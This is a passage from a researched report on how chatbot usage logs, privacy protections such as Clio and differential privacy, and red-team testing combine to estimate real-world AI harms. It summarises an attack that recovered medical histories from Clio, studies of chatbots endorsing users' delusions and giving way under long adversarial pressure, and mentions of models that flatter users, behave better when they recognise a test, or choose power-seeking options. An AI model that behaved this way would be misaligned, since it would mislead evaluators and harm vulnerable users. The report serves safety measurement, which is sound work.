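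Reuse is a separate problem, because a person may be happy for a company to hold a record for one purpose but object to another. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a representative 2024 survey of 3,270 UK adults. A third used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a week. Most people did not know that companies can train models on their conversations, or that they could opt out. Safety testing gets less publicity than training, so people are probably no more aware of it. OpenAI's forecasting study covered only people who let the company use their data to improve its models. On ChatGPT's consumer plans that setting is on by default, so leaving it on is weak evidence of agreement from users who don't know it exists.

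Finally, people may censor themselves if they think someone is watching. Half of those in the UK survey said they sanitise what they type, and most said they do not share sensitive data. But this could be ordinary caution rather than a reaction to being watched, and people describe their own chatbot use inaccurately. A direct test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of users that staff may read flagged chats, then compare what the two halves disclose. If the warning mostly silenced people in trouble, it would hurt them and remove the conversations testers most need.

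### Removing names

The usual first step is to de-identify the data. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model for this that finds eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

This kind of filter can miss details that together identify someone. Suppose the widower writes that he kept a lighthouse until the government automated it, that his wife died the week of the flood, and that his daughter runs the only bakery in the village. The filter could leave every word in place, and his neighbours would recognise him at once. If one adult in 1,000 fits the first detail, one in 500 the second and one in 200 the third, and the details are independent, only one adult in 100 million fits all three. Most countries have fewer adults than that.

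A stricter filter could delete mentions of the lighthouse, the flood and the bakery, but it would probably also have to delete the bereavement, which a tester studying dependence on chatbots needs to know about. The risk of identification also grows when researchers keep a code that links one person's conversations, as Phang and colleagues did, because details that are harmless on their own can together identify someone.

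### Clio, stage by stage

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, keeps conversations away from the analyst altogether. Claude reads them, and the analyst sees only descriptions of large groups. With the widower's conversation it would work roughly like this:

1. Claude answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants. Anthropic calls the answers *facets*. Claude has instructions to leave out private information, so it might write "seeks comfort after the death of a spouse".
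2. Another model turns that sentence into an embedding, and an algorithm groups it with sentences of similar meaning from other conversations.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. The widower can't form a group alone, however often he writes.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
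5. An auditing model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. Clio then sorts the rest into broader categories for the analyst to browse.

In the check of 5,000 conversations, the share with identifying details fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% after the first stage, and to zero in the group descriptions. The auditor that produced these figures was itself a model, and although it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, it could still miss a rare leak. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several stages might fail in the same way at once.

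*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat Clio's privacy protections. It used a local copy of Clio, run on invented medical chats mixed with public ones. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. This was enough to recover the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The auditing model missed major leaks. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

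Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that an attacker would not know when the company would draw its sample or what the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would also have to get through random sampling and human review. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from the descriptions it planned to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

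Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed an outsider who works only from published material. Someone who knew a study's design in advance, such as a friend of the researchers, would have an advantage. The 65% figure is not an estimate of the danger to a real Claude user, since the live system is much larger and harder to reach. But the experiment shows that Clio's protection depends partly on attacks being inconvenient, and they can become less so as AI makes it easier to run many accounts.

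A bigger limit for users is that Anthropic removes some of these layers when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that in these safety runs the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio looks at broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior", which fits the research runs but not the safety runs.

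The privacy protections are strongest when Anthropic counts what people do and weaker when it may act against somebody, because staff can't investigate or ban accounts using anonymous totals. For example, Clio once grouped many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and banned them.

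### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead gives a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains the widower's conversation and the other does not. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if for every set S of possible results

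Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much difference one conversation can make, and smaller values protect people better. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

If ε is 1 and δ is ignored, any result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with the widower's conversation in the data as without it. This caps the likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for suicide predictors. If a snoop thinks there is a 1% chance that the widower's conversation is in the data, reading the results can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%.

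| ε | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 17 | 24 million | over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn much less.

Companies meet the limit by adding random noise. When ε is 1, the noise needed to protect a simple count usually changes it by no more than two. A count of 5,000 conversations about grief remains as useful as before, but a count of three conversations about a new delusion becomes nearly useless. Systems of this kind normally suppress counts that small anyway.

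*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chat logs at Google. It groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise to each group's centre, size and keyword counts. A model then describes each group from its most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations.

The team tested Urania on a public dataset and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. Topic coverage, a measure of how many of the copy's topics Urania also found, was 0.907 without any privacy noise, 0.723 on the loosest privacy setting and 0.078 on the strictest. On the strictest setting, the number of groups had also fallen from about 3,700 to 300.

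Each noisy step uses up some privacy, and the steps' ε values add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 in the strictest published version and 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17 in the loosest. Even the strictest version is not very strict, since an ε of 5 still permits a likelihood ratio of 148. Urania lost most of its topics at that setting. Model graders rated its descriptions better than the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but when they scored the two separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

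Urania's guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, and the widower has had one every night for three months. Under the formula, the limit is e^(2ε) for two conversations and e^(10ε) for ten, which is about 22,000 even when ε is 1. For 90 conversations, the guarantee provides no meaningful protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history as an open problem.

Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to people's requests to make and edit images, and says the summaries won't contain personal information even if the keywords do. The mathematical guarantee is slightly weaker, because it limits only the influence of any single conversation. A private fact that hundreds of people typed, such as a rumour about a celebrity's illness, could still appear in a summary.

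Newer privacy methods lose less information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorts conversations into a table of detailed categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On questions about WildChat with definite answers, this method was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier private method. It still performed poorly on questions about long sequences of changing topics. This limits its use for studying delusions, where a tester may want to know how a conversation about physics turned into one about being chosen.

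### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Many businesses pay for zero data retention, a promise that the developer will keep none of their data. This promise conflicts with safety monitoring because some misuse, including some threats of violence, shows up only when the developer looks at several requests together.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic later softened the rule, saying it would let these customers hold the data on their own servers.

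OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a different arrangement, Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff can't read the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text, for example to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because American law obliges it to report them.

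OpenAI's developer documentation now cites the technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September 2026. The documentation also describes an option called Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. OpenAI may then keep flagged conversations and have people read them.

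The design makes it hard for OpenAI to know how well its detector works. Measuring precision requires reading flagged conversations, and OpenAI sees only those that customers hand over. A hospital wrongly flagged for planning an attack is much more likely to share its logs than a real attacker is. False alarms will therefore be overrepresented among the flags OpenAI can check, and OpenAI will learn almost nothing about the cases its detector missed.

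OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also doesn't protect the widower, because it covers eligible business and API customers but not consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Most conversations about loneliness and suicide presumably take place on those consumer plans.

### What European law allows

The GDPR treats health data as a *special category* of personal data, which a company may use only with explicit consent or under one of a few exceptions, such as certain scientific research. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the special categories also cover facts that data reveals only indirectly. The case concerned Lithuanian officials whose published declarations named their partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a score for how likely a user is to be depressed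 would probably count as health data, even if the user never mentioned depression.

*Purpose limitation* forbids a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The rule is looser for research and statistics, provided the company has safeguards. Counting how often a model lies about its work fits that exception fairly well. Scoring named users for suicide risk and then acting on the scores does not, because acting on them goes beyond research.

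The GDPR also gives people a right not to face decisions that a machine makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Suggesting a helpline number is unlikely to count, but reporting someone to the police might. A company can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve every flag. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily.

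None of these rules covers truly anonymous data, so much depends on what counts as anonymous. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, published draft guidelines on this. Anthropic uses the draft's three tests to assess what it shares from Clio. The tests require that nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic also borrows the UK regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who tries to identify somebody using any public source. Anthropic assumes that this person has the best AI models.

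The widower's story would fail these tests even with his name removed, while a description of several hundred conversations about bereavement would probably pass. But the conversations are still personal data when Claude first reads them, so a company needs a lawful basis for that step even if the final result is anonymous.

### What American courts have ordered

In the United States, lawsuits have tested the privacy of chat logs more than any general privacy law has. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

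Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million de-identified consumer conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order restricts who can see the conversations, but the users who wrote them had nothing to do with the dispute, and their life stories remain in the text after their names are removed. The December 2026 order in the Tumbler Ridge case goes further in one respect, since it opens a named person's conversations to the public.

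Because of these orders, a company that keeps logs for safety testing can't fully promise what will happen to them. A litigant can ask a judge for a research archive of conversations about suicide, even if the company had good reasons to keep it. Deleting the text once a classifier has labelled it reduces that risk but prevents anyone from checking the labels.

### What protection costs the research

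Privacy protections hinder studies of psychological harm most, because these studies have to follow the same people for months, and population forecasts least, because they don't depend on knowing who the users are.

Anthropic does not currently support research that uses Clio to follow people over time. It draws a new random sample for each outside study because combining several studies of the same people would make them easier to identify. A tester could learn that conversations about dead spouses became more common between April and May, but not whether any of those users got worse.

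Aggregation also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations but saw only the totals and descriptions. Claude's answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and bad categories were hard to spot because nobody could read the conversations behind them. The teams practised on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

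The descriptions can also make things sound worse than they are. According to Anthropic, Claude may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy", and it will find a problem in every conversation if asked for one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The company therefore advises using fixed categories, not open-ended groups, to measure how common a harm is. People still have to check those categories against real text. To validate the original Clio, staff read 200 conversations.

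Opt-outs change who is in the data. Suppose 10% of users opt out, and 1% of them come to harm, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. The true rate is 0.28%, but the developer measures 0.2% and misses more than a third of the people harmed. The error can also change over time. If a news story about chat monitoring persuades thousands of troubled users to opt out, the measured rate of harm will fall that month even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Developers can still let people refuse, but they should publish how many users have opted out alongside any trend.

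### Asking people instead

One alternative is to recruit a panel of users who agree to share their conversations and answer questions about their health for a year. Researchers could then ask the widower whether he is depressed instead of guessing from his typing, which would give them a measure of depression separate from the behaviour used to predict it. He would know what he had agreed to and could leave the panel. In the ChatGPT trial, people's answers at the start predicted their later loneliness far better than their hours of use did, so asking may be more respectful and more accurate than covert inference.

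The privacy terms for Anthropic Interviewer, Anthropic's research interviews with users, allow the company to combine people's answers with summaries of their Claude use and to compare the answers of anyone who takes part more than once. A panel for studying harm would also need regular health questionnaires and permission to examine how each person's conversations changed.

Panels have serious limits. Volunteers can differ from other users, as Zhang and colleagues' log donors did, and somebody planning an attack will not sign up. People who do join may write differently because they know a researcher will read it, which is another form of self-censorship.

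A panel of 10,000 people would be large enough to study dependence, poor sleep or loneliness quite well, but too small to test a predictor of suicide deaths. At a suicide rate of 0.01% a year, researchers would expect only one death a year in the panel.

Informed consent also requires more than a signature. A man who believes that his chatbot passes on messages from his dead wife may not understand what he is agreeing to, and he may not think he has a problem for anyone to study. If he mentions his daughter throughout his conversations, researchers would be studying information about her without her consent. They would also have to decide beforehand what to do if he wrote that he wanted to die, and tell him their plan when he joined.

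For common psychological harms, a well-run panel of volunteers could replace most covert scoring of individual users. A developer would still need data from ordinary use to count a model's faults. It would also need some monitoring of accounts to catch fraud and violence, because the people responsible won't volunteer for a panel.

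## How would such predictions be used alongside red-team results?

A developer can learn from ordinary usage data how often people ask its chatbot about mixing medicines. Red teamers will try 40 different ways to get a dangerous answer, which few of those people will do. Neither source shows whether anyone who got such an answer then took the pills.

The developer can estimate exposure from usage data and use red teaming to estimate how often the model fails in a given situation, especially when someone is pushing it to fail. It can estimate what happens after a failure from studies that follow people. For deliberate misuse, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a similar division, with red teaming to find out whether a system can do something harmful at all, experiments to measure how well it does it, and monitoring and incident reports to learn whether people use it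 that way.

### Exposure, failure and consequence

For N conversations, the three estimates combine like this:

expected harm = N × Σ (eₛ × fₛ × cₛ)

The sum covers every kind of situation *s*. The exposure eₛ is the share of conversations in which the situation arises, fₛ is the share of those conversations in which the model fails, and cₛ is the average harm that follows a failure, measured in a unit such as hospital visits.

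Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about mixing two particular medicines, the model gives a dangerous answer in 2% of them, and one in 200 people who get that answer ends up in hospital. Then 100 million conversations will include 10,000 about the medicines, which will lead to 200 dangerous answers and one hospital visit. Errors in the three estimates multiply, so if each true value were three times its estimate, there would be 27 hospital visits.

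Exposure is the quantity developers know best, at least for the recent traffic they are allowed to study. They know much less about it for a feature nobody has used yet. Failure rates are harder to estimate because they depend on how people phrase a request and how long they persist.

Consequence is by far the least known. The figure of one in 200 is invented, and for most harms nobody has a real one to put in its place. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, so they leave open what a person could do with it. The researchers propose experiments on *uplift*, which compare people using ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main measure is

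U = performance with the AI ÷ performance without it

If 10% of people complete a task using web search and 30% complete it with the AI's help, the uplift, U, is 3. For ethical reasons, the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins, and success at a stand-in may not predict success at the harmful task. Uplift also applies only to misuse. Researchers would have to follow users over time to estimate how often a chatbot's declaration of love leaves someone worse off.

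### Choosing scenarios from logs

Red teamers usually test situations that they or their managers thought of. Developers can use logs to add situations that have already come up, and to decide which deserve the most attention. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about relationships carried far more potential for harm than those about software, which is a good reason to write more tests about relationships. But logs can't contain an attack that nobody has tried, so developers still need red teamers to invent new ones.

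Logs also record how people phrase their requests, which can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without adding any tricks. For a question about spreading xenophobia, one rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, and most would have made less difference, but a tester who tries only one tidy version of a question could still badly misjudge the risk.

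### Building simulated users

Replaying an old conversation tests only the next reply. To test a longer exchange, developers can use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a given history or state of mind.

In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues built simulated users whose distress increased in stages. They had a model recombine features from 40 real case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions into 30 invented people. Each had one of three kinds of belief: that the AI was conscious or godlike, that they depended on it emotionally, or that they had a spiritual mission.

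Every conversation had 16 turns and four phases. The simulated user moved from casual chat to mild distress, then to distress that disrupted daily life, and finally to thoughts of self-harm or of hurting others. The researchers varied how quickly the distress grew. They also simulated each invented person twice, with and without the delusion but with the same distress, so any large difference between the two versions should come from the delusion.

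When the simulated user was distressed but not delusional, each of the six chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in fewer than 6% of its replies. When the user was also delusional, the rate stayed below 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but it was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. The chatbots detected distress about as often in both versions, but the delusion made them up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help.

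Telling a chatbot to check for delusional beliefs and then plan its response reduced its endorsement of delusions, but telling it to assess the user's distress before replying did not. Even when told to check for delusional beliefs, the chatbot recommended help less often to users with delusions than to users without them.

Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked whether the simulated users behaved as intended. Their agreement with the intended labels was high for distress (kappa 0.81) but only moderate for delusions (0.57). This supports the comparison between chatbots, but 61% is not an estimate for real users, because the 30 simulated users were not sampled from any company's customers and real people with delusions may write quite differently from a language model playing one.

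Simulated users can also be hostile. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) used a language model to repeatedly press three open models for harmful medical advice or information about weapons. The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time. By the 11th message, counting messages from both sides, the rate was 38% to 61%, and by the 101st it was 15% to 44%. Replies kept getting less safe even when the simulated user's messages became milder, so a model's earlier concessions may make later ones more likely. The study used only two opening requests and one automatic classifier, so the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages.

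A failure rate at the 101st message matters little if almost nobody gets that far. Even among the 19 people who gave researchers their logs after being harmed, half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A developer could use its own logs to find out how many users continue for 100 messages and what they usually ask for, then have the same proportion of its simulated users continue that long.

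### Weighting the results

A good red team deliberately spends most of its time on risky situations, so its raw failure rate will be far too high for ordinary use. Suppose risky situations make up 0.1% of traffic and the model fails in 10% of them. In everything else it fails 0.01% of the time. The real failure rate is

(0.001 × 0.10) + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

If the red team takes half of its test conversations from each group, it will see failures in about 5% of them, which is 250 times the real rate.

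The developer can correct this by giving each test conversation a weight, equal to its group's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test. With 10,000 test conversations, the calculation goes like this:

| | Risky situations | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Test conversations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures | 500 | 0.5 | 500.5 |
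| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 | |
| Weighted failures | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Two weighted failures in 10,000 conversations is 0.02%, the real rate.

Reweighting removes the bias from the estimate but not the noise. Half of the real failures in this example happen in ordinary conversations, where the test would find only half a failure on average. About 61% of the time it will find none there, and the estimate will be near 0.01%. If it finds one, the estimate will be about 0.03%. For the overall rate, this test is no more precise than 10,000 conversations picked at random. Its advantage is that it includes 5,000 examples of risky situations, while a random sample would include about 10. A developer that cared only about the overall rate would do best to take about 3% of its test from risky situations.

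Weights can also become too large. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this happens when a test contains too few examples of a kind of failure that is fairly important in reality. A single example may then carry so much weight that the estimate changes greatly depending on whether the test includes it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits this by mixing some ordinary cases into a test that otherwise concentrates on likely failures. Weighting cannot correct for a situation that the test leaves out entirely.

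### Setting thresholds and checking them after release

The developer should decide what failure rate it will accept before it sees the results, when it is less tempted to choose a convenient number. It should also allow for forecasting error. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and half of the errors were larger. If a developer will tolerate 30 failures per 100,000 conversations, a forecast of 20 leaves just enough room for an error of 1.5 times, so a cautious developer would want a lower forecast.

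Exposure to risky situations can change even when the model does not. In the reweighting example, if risky situations doubled to 0.2% of traffic, the real failure rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.03%.

After release, Williams and colleagues check whether any important kind of fault has appeared that they were not already counting, whether known faults became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. It also helps to check separately how often people ask about a risky subject and how often the model fails when they do. If dangerous answers about medicines double, either twice as many people are asking or the model is failing twice as often, and a developer can find out which by counting the questions. The developer might add a warning to the product if more people are asking, but should change the model if it is failing more often.

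Each new failure should then go back to the red team. Suppose the logs show a chatbot telling one user that a missed insulin dose doesn't matter. Red teamers can vary the drug, the wording and the user's age to learn how far the fault extends, and the developer can search other conversations to see how often the situation comes up. The most informative variations become part of the test for the next model. The developer can also search its logs for cases of a fault that the red team discovered.

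### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed sample of inputs keeps the true proportions but contains too few severe cases to measure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting such failures from near misses. A model's replies vary, so a question that usually gets a safe answer might get a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the question's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it for every test question, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to predict the highest value among the much larger number of questions users would ask.

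To do this, they convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest questions, the share S that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extends the line, so −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions have at least a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again for each further tenfold increase.

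| Worst question among | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer that saw no failures among 1,000 questions would therefore have good reason to expect some among a million.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, some of the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is safer than a simpler method's 72%.

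They also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the example of a model choosing between creating new policies and analysing existing ones. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

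The method assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the ones real users will ask. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two mixes differ. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word as the measure. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

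Random noise usually makes these forecasts too high, but a rare kind of input missing from the test makes them too low. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one in 5,000 messages, a test of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none, while a million real messages would contain about 200. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the other prompts, and extending that line can't reveal the missing kind.

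Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where models had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On toxic prompts the reduction was only a factor of 3.2, and their first attempts there left the models unable to reply normally. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the approach is unproven for the large models that most people use.

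Angell and colleagues improved the elicitation probabilities, a different part of the forecast. They alter a model's internal signals to make an unsafe copy, collect harmful replies from it, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. The method can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 with about 500 replies. It also gave good forecasts of the worst risk among unseen questions. However, they split their reworded questions at random, so the unseen ones probably included many rewordings of questions already in the test. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have.

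Usage data could help supply the missing kinds of input, because a developer can take test questions from real traffic and search it for unusual ones. Even then, the forecasts are better as warnings than as proof of safety. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) urges similar caution about estimating the shape of extreme risks from limited tests.

### How much do the red team's choices matter?

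The failure rate a red team finds also depends on its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods, then wrote 45 versions of instructions based on five real sets. They gave each version to the same attacking model, which launched 22,500 attacks in total on five target models, including itself.

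Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. Examples and definitions varied only between the five original sets, so something else about those sets could explain both differences. The result for subject matter is firmer because the researchers chose it themselves. Changing the type of harm the attacker was told to look for shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Few reported failures may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the instructions were poor.

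Testers can disagree about which attacks worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They then applied eight automatic graders to the same 1,040 replies from two versions of Meta's Llama model.

The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. Llama-3 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-2 under OpenAI's moderation filter (7.7% against 3.5%) but less vulnerable under another widely used grader (1.9% against 4.4%), though the second difference could be due to chance. The one person who labelled the responses by hand found little difference between the models, but another reader might have judged some responses differently. The moderation filter had flagged many refusals just because they mentioned bombs,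 and the other grader had missed fake news stories.

These problems matter when a developer puts red-team results into the expected-harm formula. If the red team counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, and the team studying real traffic counts only replies that could hurt someone, their rates can't be combined. Both teams should use the same definition of failure and the same grader, and check the grader on both red-team and real conversations. The red team should also publish its instructions, or at least describe them.

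### When tests and usage data disagree

If a red team finds a fault easily but it almost never appears in the logs, the situation that triggers it may be rare. Alternatively, attackers may not have discovered it yet, the grader may be missing it in real conversations, or the people affected may have opted out of research. If the fault is common in the logs but the red team never found it, the testers may have overlooked the situation, or the model may have behaved better because it recognised the test. A developer should find out which explanation is right before trusting the more reassuring result.

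A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard this can be for outsiders. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users under 18, in August. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that assesses media and technology for children, called it an unacceptable risk. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the organisation's testers wrote 390 messages about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them needed a crisis response. The testers compared the new version with the one teenagers could use before August.

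| Response to the 201 messages | Before August | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline number | 33% | 23% |
| Mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advised telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The testers also linked about a dozen teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Engadget reports that ChatGPT sent the parents no alerts. The L.A. Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* says it sent only a handful.

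OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which can take a few hours after someone links the accounts. It said the tests did not reflect how the protections work in practice. The same day, it reported that nearly 1.2 million teenagers had used its interactive learning visuals in one week, and that fewer than 2% of teenage users had spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT.

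OpenAI's objection could explain the missing alerts. It explains less well why the chatbot gave hotline numbers less often, because a chatbot can give a number without any link to a parent's account. It would explain that drop only if the test accounts were not yet using the teenage version. The drop, from about 66 messages to 46, is probably not just chance. If the testers sent each message once to each version, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40.

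OpenAI's figures don't address the criticism either, because the number of teenagers who use learning visuals has no bearing on how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager. Fewer than 2% could also be a lot of people, almost 200,000 if 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media measured how often ChatGPT failed on messages its testers wrote, and OpenAI has records of what real teenagers wrote. Combining the two could largely settle the dispute. OpenAI could take accounts whose parental controls had been active for at least a day, count the conversations that should have triggered an alert, and publish how many did and how long the alerts took. It could also show how often real messages resemble each of the 201 test messages. The institute that ran the tests gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, and its head has asked OpenAI to share its data.

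### Why do two very different tests agree?

Agreement between predictions and red-team results can also be puzzling. The WildChat ranking by Sheahan and Carroll closely matched the one from Petri, although Petri's scenarios are designed to bring out serious faults such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

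If developers can use ordinary conversations to predict which models would behave badly when the stakes are high, they could learn a lot about severe risks from cheap, harmless data. Sheahan and Carroll consider this possible, but they also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, which also appear in WildChat. In that case, neither ranking would be much evidence about severe failures. They don't know which explanation is right.

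Release dates may also contribute to the agreement between the two tests. Scores followed a similar trend over time in both, and any two tests on which models steadily improve will rank them in much the same order.

Another concern is that the judge that labelled the WildChat replies, an OpenAI model, may favour models trained under the same company's rules. Changing the judge to OpenAI's o3 reversed the order of only five of the 105 pairs in the full set of 15 models, but o3 could share that preference. A better check would use judges from several companies, compare only models released at about the same time, and rank them only on Petri's most severe scenarios. If WildChat still predicted that ranking, the more hopeful explanation would look much stronger.

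### Rare catastrophes and small groups

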